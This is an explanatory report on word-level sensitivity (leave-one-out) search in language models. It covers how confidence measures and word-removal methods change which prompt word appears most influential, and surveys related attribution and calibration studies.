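# Word-level sensitivity search: finding the prompt word a language model's confidence depends on most

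## The basic idea: remove one word and see how the model's confidence moves

Word-level sensitivity search is a procedure for finding the word in a prompt that a language model's answer depends on most. A researcher gives the model the full prompt and records its confidence in its answer. The researcher then removes one word, runs the model again, and records its confidence in the same answer. The researcher repeats this for every word in the full prompt, and the word whose removal changes the confidence most is the most influential. This report uses a descriptive name for the procedure, which researchers call leave-one-out, occlusion, erasure or word importance in their papers.

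The calculation is a single subtraction. Interpreting the difference is harder and requires a rough understanding of how the model gets from the prompt to the answer.

### How a language model arrives at a probability

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. The prompt "Which river flows through Vienna? Answer:" might split into eight tokens: the five words of the question, the question mark, "Answer" and the colon. But words can also split into several tokens, so removing one token may remove only part of a word. One German title in the textbook has 12 words and 27 tokens.

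The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, from about a dozen to a hundred or so. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of one layer as a plain sum:

new vector = old vector + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

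The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, while attention brings in information from other positions. Attention compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier ones, weights each by how well it matches, and adds up the weighted results. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the sentence opening "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The vector at "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", since "it" could refer to either. The vectors at all the positions together make up the model's representation of the prompt.

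In the left-to-right models that most people use, attention only runs backward, so the vector at "Vienna" can include information about "river", but not the reverse. To predict the next token, the model uses the vector at the last position, here the colon, to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. "Vienna" can therefore affect the answer only through what attention carries forward from its position, either directly to the colon or through the tokens between. Deleting the word removes its vector and can change every vector after it, but leaves the earlier vectors unchanged.

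The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. In the textbook's example, a model might give 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after "So long and thanks for". A model answers questions the same way. Its training text is full of questions followed by answers, so an answer is a likely continuation after a question and a marker such as "Answer:". If the answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. For example, a two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72.

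Researchers write this quantity on three scales. Suppose the answer probability is 0.8.

- The probability itself is 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The log-probability is the natural logarithm of 0.8, about −0.22. Certainty is 0, and the value falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Products of token probabilities become sums, which is convenient for long answers.
- The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance for divided by the chance against. Here that is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Even chances give 0.

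Which of two changes is bigger can depend on the scale. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 are both 0.09 in probability, but the first is far larger in log-odds (2.40 against 0.36) and smaller in log-probability (0.10 against 0.18). Within a single prompt, the choice of scale cannot change which word causes the largest fall, because every score starts from the same full-prompt value. It matters when a researcher compares prompts, or counts rises in confidence as well as falls.

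### The leave-one-out score

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the score of a word as

score of word i = p(y | full prompt) − p(y | prompt without word i)

Here y is the answer the model gave to the full prompt, and p(y | …) is the probability of that answer given the text after the bar. The score is positive when removing the word lowers the model's confidence. Scoring every word in an n-word prompt takes n runs in addition to the original one.

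The Vienna prompt illustrates the scoring, with invented figures. Given the full text, the model assigns "Danube" a probability of 0.92. Without "Vienna", the prompt becomes "Which river flows through? Answer:", and the probability drops to 0.12, so "Vienna" scores 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80. Removing "flows" instead lowers the probability to 0.91, so "flows" scores 0.01. Removing "Which" raises it to 0.94, so "Which" scores −0.02.

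The answer being scored stays fixed throughout. With "Vienna" removed, the model might give "Nile" a probability of 0.7, but the score measures only the change in the probability of "Danube".

*AISA* (2026), a paper on highway construction safety, still uses this formula, applying it to a classifier of written narratives and interpreting the scores in the usual way. A large positive score means that the word supported the prediction, a negative score means that it counted against the prediction, and a score near zero means that the prediction did not depend on it. The interpretation of zero is the least reliable of the three, because a word can score zero when another word in the prompt carries the same information. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea from one label to a whole response, measuring a prompt token's importance by how much including it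 raises the probability of the response the model produced.

### Where the idea came from

The method began with image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on the background. They slid a gray square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most likely label became "tennis ball".

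Another of their photographs showed a car with lettering on it. The strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. What a network represents most strongly may not be what its answer depends on most, and the same difference has appeared when the method is applied to language.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to text. Their models were small networks, each trained for a single task rather than prompted. A four-layer network tagged each word's part of speech using the word and its neighbors, and recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, classified the sentiment of film reviews. They erased input words, single dimensions of word vectors, and units inside the network. They scored each word by the relative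 change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when it was erased. In their most accurate sentiment model, "masterpiece" scored highest, at 104, followed by "sweetest" at 47 and "dreadful" at 44.

Those figures look odd beside a score of 0.80 because Li and colleagues divided the change by its starting value. That value is close to zero when the model is already nearly certain, so a harmful erasure can produce an enormous score. The score for a helpful erasure cannot fall below −1.

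### Why people run such searches

One reason is debugging, since the scores show someone repairing a model which constructions it handles badly. Li and colleagues ranked the words whose removal improved a sentiment model's prediction. "Skip" scored −0.83 in the favorable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in praise for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The signs depend on which answer the researcher tracks, though. Li and colleagues tracked the correct label, while the formula of Feng and colleagues tracks the model's own answer. If the model had called the first review unfavorable, the second method would have given "skip" a positive score for supporting the mistake.

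Auditors use the search differently, to check whether a model relies on a detail that should not matter. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, show two requests for legal advice. The answers to one depended mainly on the alleged crime, while the answers to the other were sensitive to the person's name, which had no bearing on the question. The researchers assumed no access to the model's internals, so they swapped each token for others close in meaning, sampled many answers before and after, and measured how much the two sets differed. They needed many samples because a model can answer the same prompt differently by chance. They suggest that sensitivity to the name could prompt further investigation, which seems right. One example cannot show how often such reliance occurs, or whether people with some names get worse advice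 than others.

Other researchers want to learn how a model processes a question. Feng and colleagues gave a 2017 reading-comprehension system a passage about two football teams and asked, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The system answered correctly, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.89 in the start and end of the answer. With "Broncos" removed, a person could not tell which team the question was about, but the system gave the same answer with confidences of 0.92 and 0.88. Feng and colleagues attribute the word's near-zero score to a flaw in the model. In their view, the method accurately showed that the model neglected a word people need.

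A much newer model showed the opposite result. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on yes-or-no questions from CLADDER, a program that generates puzzles about cause and effect. They removed one token at a time and ran each version 100 times. The model answered one question correctly every time, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy to about 0%. Since there were only two possible answers, the model had switched reliably to the wrong one. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, accuracy started at 8%, and removing any one of several tokens raised it to almost 100%.

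Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models exploit superficial patterns in the generated text. The "hard" result would be weak evidence by itself, because the deletion leaves a broken compound and the model may be reacting to the damage. But they also removed the background conditions and the description of the causal structure, without which formal causal reasoning cannot settle the question, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The finding that an incidental token flips the answer and the finding that essential passages hardly matter support the conclusion much better together than either does alone.

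### The three choices that decide the result

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. It traces their logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. The paper defines each method by three choices: how it removes a feature, what model behavior it measures, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. In a search for one word, the third choice is how to pick the most influential word. The studies above all remove something and observe the result, but they differ on all three choices.

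| Study | What it measures | How it removes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | Probability of the correct class | Gray square over a patch | A map over the image |
| Li and colleagues | Log-likelihood of the correct label | Word erased | A ranking, averaged over many texts |
| Feng and colleagues | Probability of the model's own answer | Word left out | One score per word |
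| Rauba and colleagues | Difference between sets of sampled answers | Swap for near neighbors | A score with a significance test |
| Clarke and colleagues | Accuracy over 100 runs | Token left out | The change at each token |

The measure matters because accuracy can stay at 100% while the answer's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, so a word may seem unimportant on one measure and important on the other. The removal method matters because deleting a word damages the sentence and swapping it changes the question, and the model may respond to either effect. The rule for choosing the top word can also reverse a result. In the CLADDER question that began at 8%, the large changes were all increases in accuracy, so a search for the largest drop would miss them all, while a search for the largest change in either direction would rank one of them first.

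## What counts as the model's confidence

A sensitivity score is a change in confidence, so a researcher has to decide what to count as confidence before running a search. There are at least five candidates.

- The answer probability is the probability of one fixed answer, usually the one the model gave to the full prompt. Feng and colleagues use it in their leave-one-out formula.
- The top probability is the probability of whichever answer comes first after the removal, even if it is a new answer.
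- Margin and entropy describe how the probability spreads over the options. The margin is the top answer's probability minus the runner-up's. Entropy takes in every option, and is lowest when one option has all the probability and highest when all are equal.
- Agreement is the share of answers that match when the researcher runs the same prompt many times.
- Stated confidence is what the model reports, in words or numbers, when someone asks how sure it is.

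Entropy falls as confidence rises, so researchers usually reverse the scale. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) divides the entropy by its maximum for that number of options and subtracts the result from 1. The score then ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for certainty.

### An example where the measures disagree

Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Without word A, the probabilities become 0.08, 0.88, 0.02 and 0.02. Without word B, they become 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. (All the figures are invented.)

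| Measure | Full prompt | Without A | Without B | Larger drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | A (0.82 against 0.45) |
| Top probability | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.45 | B (0.45 against 0.02) |
| Margin | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 | B (0.70 against 0.05) |
| Entropy-based confidence | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.11 | B (0.58 against 0.03) |

Removing A makes the model switch to another answer with almost as much confidence. Removing B leaves the original answer the most probable, but by a much smaller margin. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's name changes a decision should therefore track the answer probability, because the top probability would barely change if the decision reversed this way. Someone studying what makes a model less certain would do better with the top probability or the entropy.

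The ranking by agreement depends on which answer the samples are compared with. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, the share matching the original answer will be about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.45, so A ranks first. The share matching the most common answer will be about 0.90, 0.88 and 0.45, so B ranks first. Free-text answers also need a rule for when two strings count as the same answer, as "Danube" and "the River Danube" presumably should.

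The four probabilities don't determine the model's stated confidence, so a model could report 95% for all three prompts. The researcher also has to choose whether the model rates its new answer or the original one, which is the same as choosing between the top probability and the answer probability.

### When the scale changes the ranking

Within a single prompt, probability, log-probability and log-odds all give the same ranking of drops for a fixed answer, but the rankings can differ when a researcher averages over prompts. Suppose two prompts start with answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60. Removing "not" lowers them to 0.90 and 0.58, while removing "which" lowers them to 0.98 and 0.45. The average drop in probability is 0.055 for "not" and 0.08 for "which", so "which" ranks first. The average drop in log-odds is 1.24 for "not" and 0.65 for "which", which puts "not" first because log-odds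 magnify changes near certainty.

The scales can also produce different rankings within one prompt if the researcher ranks words by absolute change and some removals raise confidence. If confidence starts at 0.90, a fall to 0.80 is a larger change in probability than a rise to 0.98 (0.10 against 0.08), but in log-odds the rise is about twice as large as the fall (1.69 against 0.81).

Researchers can score an answer by adding its tokens' log-probabilities or by averaging them. For one fixed answer, the choice doesn't affect the ranking of prompt words, because the answer's length never changes. But when a researcher compares options of different lengths, it can change which option ranks first, and with it the top probability, margin and entropy. For example, a one-token option with a log-probability of −1 ranks above a four-token option with a total of −2 if the researcher adds, but below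 it if the researcher averages, because the longer option then scores −0.5.

### The text before the answer

The probability of an answer depends on everything that precedes it, including instructions that only cover how to reply. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the size of this effect. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B) on questions from four datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU). Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 questions.

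Kim and Kang first asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the answer fixed and recomputed the model's probability for it after different introductory text. Their token score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so an answer does not score lower just because it has more tokens. An answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.8 gets a token score of about 0.85, although the product of the two probabilities is 0.72.

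They judged the scores in two standard ways:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bins by confidence. If answers with an average confidence of 0.8 are right 60% of the time, their bin has a gap of 0.2.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect separation.

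When only the question and "Answer:" came before the answer, the mean token score was 0.149 and its AUROC was 0.568, barely above chance. When the answer followed the prompt that had produced it, which ended in "Guess:", the mean rose to 0.732 and the AUROC to 0.757. The answers and their correctness labels were the same in both cases. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the change in text must have reordered the answers as well as raised their scores.

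The token score was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the longer prompt, yet the average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308.

Stated confidence, which Kim and Kang also held fixed, had an AUROC of 0.702, higher than the token score in one set-up and lower in the other. This may help explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. According to Kim and Kang, Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions.

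To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Kim and Kang crossed four versions of the instructions with the two markers.

| Text before the marker | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean score after "Answer:" | Mean score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
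| Confidence prompt without its request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

The instruction to give a short guess made the largest difference under both markers. Changing "Answer:" to "Guess:" helped when the question stood alone, but barely changed the AUROC once the instruction was included. With the "Guess:" marker, asking for a probability raised the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732 and left the AUROC almost unchanged. Kim and Kang warn that the size of each effect depends on the order of the edits, so the table can't be used to assign each part of the prompt a fixed share of the total.

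The instruction to answer briefly probably has this effect because it keeps the model from starting with an introductory phrase. A chat model that receives only the question may well begin with "The river is", which takes probability away from "Danube" as the first word even if the model would name the right river a few words later.

Part of a word's sensitivity score may come from how confidence is measured. An example is the prompt "Which river flows through Vienna? Give only the name." Deleting "only" might lower the probability that the reply starts with "Danube" from 0.92 to 0.40, because the model becomes more likely to reply in a full sentence. "Only" would then get a score of 0.52, although the model could be as sure of the river as before.

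The set-up also affects the scores of words in the question itself. An answer that starts at 0.15 cannot lose more than 0.15, however important the deleted word is, while one that starts at 0.73 can lose far more. The choice of answer also biases the scores. Kim and Kang compared two answers from the same model to each question, one produced under the confidence prompt and one under the short-guess instruction. After the bare question, the two answers' scores differed by only 0.008. Under the confidence prompt, the answer that prompt had produced scored 0.187 higher. A word search normally tracks the answer selected under the full prompt, so some of the fall after any deletion may come simply from changing the prompt that selected it.

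An easy check is to run the search under two different sets of instructions. If "Vienna" ranks first under both, the wording of the instructions is probably not the reason.

The problem is smaller for multiple-choice questions. When the models answered by choosing a lettered option, changing the text moved the AUROC comparison between stated confidence and the token score by only 0.043 on average, compared with 0.189 for free-text answers. The simpler of the two multiple-choice prompts already included an instruction to give only a letter, which fits the finding that the instruction matters most. Size does not seem to help, since the shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B. The shift was smaller in base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, and its direction varied. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers, or models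 that reason before answering.

### What stated confidence responds to

An answer's wording also affects how sure a model says it is, even though the model is rating the answer instead of assigning a probability to its exact wording. On TriviaQA questions, Kim and Kang gave the models two correct forms of the same answer, and the reference form received 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative.

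They also supplied right answers and plausible wrong ones across all four datasets. The right answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average, and in 46% of pairs the two ratings were identical. Ratings this coarse make a word search difficult, because many deletions may leave the rating unchanged, and those words would all tie at zero.

Researchers can get a finer scale by asking the model whether its answer is true and reading the probability of the token "True". Phalod tested this on five open models with two verification prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, it raised Qwen-7B's AUROC to 0.886, from 0.555 with length-averaged answer probabilities. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it lowered TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363, so wrong answers tended to receive more confidence than right ones. The result also depends on the wording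 of the verification prompt. Rewording it changed Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence has any connection to what it does by letting models abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, where the prompt specified λ. With confidence c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average, which is positive only when c is above λ/(1 + λ). A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is above about 0.91 when the penalty is 10, or about 0.99 when it is 100.

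Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, but the models' stated confidence and rate of abstention changed little. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. With penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions agreed with the rule in only 12% to 62% of cases. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

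Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The first claim is doubtful for this exam. Applying the rule to the stated numbers improved every model's score, but all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question.

There is good evidence in the other direction. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options, first without and then with an option to abstain. In all four models, stated confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second, even after the researchers accounted for token-based confidence. Token-based confidence also predicted abstention after they accounted for stated confidence.

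In Gemma, they then added a vector associated with high or low confidence to the model's internal state. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. They built the vector from trials in which the best answer led the abstention option by a large or a small margin, so it may carry a preference for abstaining along with confidence. This makes the result weaker evidence than the size of the effect suggests. They also based the vector on token-based confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a related test in Gemma 4 with a direction based on stated confidence, which could also bias the choice to answer or abstain. The paper attributes this to an internal state that influences both the reported confidence and the choice, rather than to the reported number.

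The two sets of results are compatible. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model requires more confidence before answering when the penalty for mistakes rises, while Kumaran and colleagues tested whether it abstains on the questions where its confidence is low. A model can abstain on those questions without adjusting to the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues also gave the models a cut-off in percent when they varied the required confidence, so no model had to derive one from a penalty. Even then, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions for most cut-offs until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the most effective one.

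Stated confidence therefore seems to carry some information about how a model will behave, but it is a poor stand-in for token probability. Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between the two across questions. They did not remove words, so the correlation between sensitivity scores based on the two measures could be higher or lower. Still, there is no reason to expect the same word to rank first on both.

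### When the provider hides token probabilities

With an open model, a researcher can compute all five measures. The most capable commercial models often leave only agreement and stated confidence.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as not supporting log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol does not offer that option, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Researchers can therefore get token probabilities from those three only with reasoning switched off, which may not be how anyone uses them.

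Google has also withdrawn the feature from some models. In the developer forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them, and that this is intended.

Anthropic lets developers use its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* warns that most unsupported settings are silently ignored when developers do this, and the Chinese version of the page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists log-probabilities among them. A script that requests log-probabilities will therefore not receive them, and it will not get an error message.

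Wang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a necessary fallback for such models. Sampling is an alternative, which Rauba and colleagues used to work without access to a model's internals. It restricts the researcher to the provider's sampling settings. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. Anthropic's compatibility route also returns only one answer per request, so searching a 30-word prompt with 100 samples per version takes 3,100 requests. The resulting shares still have sampling noise of a few percentage points.

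## What counts as removing a word

A word's score depends on both the measure of confidence and what the model reads in place of the word. If a researcher takes "Vienna" out of a question, anything put in its place has a meaning or use of its own. Researchers have six main ways of removing a word from the text itself, which papers often call "operators". With an open model, they can also let the model read the word and then hide the word from later positions, which a later section covers.

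| Removal method | Altered prompt | What the researcher finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Which river flows through? | What happens if the word is missing |
| Placeholder | Which river flows through _? | What happens if a mark stands where the word was |
| Near neighbor | Which river flows through Wien? | How much a very small change to the word matters |
| Synonym or related word | Which river flows through Prague? | What happens if the prompt uses a similar word or names another thing of the same kind |
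| Word from another text | Which river flows through invoice? | What happens if an unrelated word fills the slot |
| Averaging | Vienna, London, Paris, Budapest and so on, weighted by plausibility | How much the word adds to what the rest of the prompt suggests |

Each of the six methods risks damaging the sentence, changing the question, or both.

### Deletion and placeholders

Deleting a word is the most direct test of its absence because it adds nothing to the prompt. But deleting some words makes the sentence ungrammatical. "Which long river flows through Vienna?" is still a good sentence without "long" but not without "Vienna", so deletion may favor words that the grammar requires. Deletion can also produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "The drug is not safe" becomes "The drug is safe". It also shifts the position of every later token.

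In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) replaced each word of the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), one at a time, with an underscore as a placeholder. For example, "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" became "_ concisely and always suggest using Python". They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B, and measured changes in the length, readability and topic of the replies rather than in confidence. They suggested substituting real words as a next step.

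A placeholder such as an underscore keeps later tokens in position if it has as many tokens as the word it replaces. But underscores appear in training data, for example in fill-in-the-blank exercises. "Which river flows through _?" looks like one of these, so a model might respond with the name of a city. Part of the fall in the probability of "Danube" would then come from the underscore.

### Swapping in another word

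Replacing a word with another can keep the sentence intact, but the score then depends on the replacement. Suppose a model gives "Danube" a probability of 0.92 when the question names Vienna, 0.95 when it names Budapest, which is also on the Danube, and 0.01 when it names Prague, which is not. "Vienna" scores −0.03 if the researcher replaces it with Budapest and 0.91 with Prague. Each score compares two cities, so neither measures what happens when the question names no city.

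Rauba and colleagues use near neighbors to make the smallest change the vocabulary allows. They acknowledge that reliable neighbors are hard to find and lie at different distances, so a word may score higher simply because its neighbors are farther away.

Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, replace a word with synonyms and related words, and also delete it. They discard variants that are ungrammatical or whose meaning is too far from the original. For "breath" in "Take a deep breath", they keep "pause" and "look" but reject "glimpse". Even a close synonym can change how a model responds. When they replaced "irrelevant" with "unrelated" in one instruction, GPT-4o mini overlooked numbers written as words.

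A researcher can also draw the replacement at random from another text instead of choosing it by hand. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) takes tokens from other examples in the same dataset, excluding those associated with a particular label. This "infill" keeps the text the same length but often makes it ungrammatical. For example, "Which river flows through invoice?" is about as odd as the same question with the word missing.

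### Averaging over plausible replacements

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids relying on one replacement by averaging over every token that could fill the slot:

average = sum over all tokens t of [weight of t × p(y | prompt with t in the slot)]

score = log(p(y | full prompt) ÷ average)

A token's weight is its probability of being in the slot, given the rest of the prompt. A left-to-right model gives only next-token probabilities, so the researchers calculate the weight with Bayes' rule. They multiply each token's probability after the earlier words by the probability of the later words with that token in the slot, then rescale the products to add up to 1.

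Suppose only four cities are plausible in the Vienna question:

| City in the slot | Weight | Probability of "Danube" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Paris | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Budapest | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| Vienna | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.092 |

The average is 0.289, so the score for "Vienna" is the natural logarithm of 0.92/0.289, or about 1.16. A negative score would mean the answer was less probable with the actual word than on average.

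The original word is always among the candidates, which limits its score. If its weight is b, the average is at least b times the full-prompt probability, so the score cannot exceed log(1/b). The limit is 2.30 for a weight of 0.1 but only 0.11 for a weight of 0.9. A word that is easy to predict from the rest of the prompt will therefore score near zero, even if deleting it would change the answer completely. The paper's tests covered eight small models (137 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and seven prompts. Most tokens with scores near zero had few plausible replacements, except in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older models.

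Words with several tokens are a problem because the method averages over one token at a time. In one comparison, every model split "Passage" into two tokens, and it scored lower than the single-token word "Question" in all of them. This may be partly because one half of a word reveals the other. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the token "age" even had a negative score, because the model's response fitted better with "entence", the end of "Sentence". Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" then produced a more coherent response, but the nonsense word "Passentence" worked just as well. Averaging over both tokens together would take far more computation, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion ordered pairs.

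### The off-distribution objection

Removing a word can create off-distribution input, which is text unlike anything in the model's training data. Many researchers had worried about this before Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, set out a full argument:

1. A word's score compares the model's output on the full text with its output on an altered text.
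2. The altered text is generally unlike the training data.
3. The model had no chance to learn from data how to treat such text, so its output there depends heavily on other things, such as its random starting weights and the developers' training settings.
4. People expect the score to show how the model learned to use the word as evidence.
5. The score therefore partly reflects something other than what people expect.

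Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, trained to label single words as positive or negative. Replacing any of these words with BERT's mask token leaves a lone mask, which never appears in the sentiment data. One training run might give the lone mask a 0.3 probability of being positive, and another might give it 0.7. If both runs give "good" a probability of 0.95, the word scores 0.65 in the first and 0.25 in the second, even though both models treat it the same.

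Hooker and colleagues raised an earlier version of the objection, that researchers cannot tell whether performance falls because of lost information or because of unfamiliar text. Hase and colleagues consider this too weak. They argue that the cause is clear for a single trained model, because the researcher replaced part of the input and that changed the prediction. In their view, a model familiar with altered text would be a different model. They are right about the cause in that sense, but someone searching for an influential word also needs to know whether any damage at the same place would have lowered confidence as much. If so, the search has found a fragile position rather than an important word.

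Hase and colleagues tested how five ways of removing tokens affect accuracy. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, ten times each on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film-review sentences and judging how two sentences relate logically. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or hid them inside the model. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting tokens gave accuracy up to 4.7 percentage points lower than hiding them. Averaging over plausible replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

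Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of less familiar input, which is doubtful for averaging. Replacing "gorgeous" with "dull" gives an ordinary review, but one that points to the wrong answer. The mask token probably did well because BERT and RoBERTa learned language by filling in masked words.

To fix this, they added altered copies of the training examples, with many of the tokens removed at random. This raised BERT's accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods they tested, which did not include averaging because it takes too much computation. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

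Removing words also lowered confidence less after the retraining. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find sets of words whose removal lowered confidence most. The drop was about 56 points in ordinary models and 32 in retrained ones. This suggests that unfamiliar text caused a good part of the original drop, although the retrained models may also have learned to rely on different words.

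The objection is weaker when a researcher deletes one word from a long prompt for a modern language model. Most of the text is unchanged, and the model's training data includes plenty of text with typing errors and missing words. But in a short prompt, a single word can be a large share of the text, as with "Vienna", which is a fifth of the words in the river question.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study how removing parts of an input can push a model systematically toward one answer, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In their clearest example, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed an image classifier's diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumor was still visible. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, replacing words with the made-up string "UNKWORDS". They measure the bias by comparing how often a model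 chooses each answer on full and altered inputs, and report that it depends strongly on the share of the input removed.

Their remedy applies a linear correction to the model's output scores and leaves the model itself unchanged. For a question with four options, the correction has only 20 adjustable numbers. They fit these numbers so that the corrected outputs on altered inputs match the model's original answers. This often reduces the bias at least as much as retraining does.

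This correction takes little compute, but it may not help much with finding the most influential word. If every removal in a two-option question shifts the log-odds toward the same answer by the same amount, all the scores will be too large or too small, but the same word's removal will still cause the largest fall. The search can pick the wrong word when the bias differs from word to word, and a correction fitted to removals in general is poorly suited to finding those differences.

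### When a removal is valid

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the objection into a definition. They define an explanation as faithful only relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a margin of error. It has to meet two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within the margin.
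- Validity: the model's training covered the kind of altered input that the interventions produce.

By this definition, masking is valid only if the model saw masked text in training. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built, meets this condition. They trained it to reconstruct randomly hidden tokens, with the hidden proportion ranging from none to all, so it learned to treat a mask as a position with no information. The definition suits their own model, but the condition is reasonable for any model.

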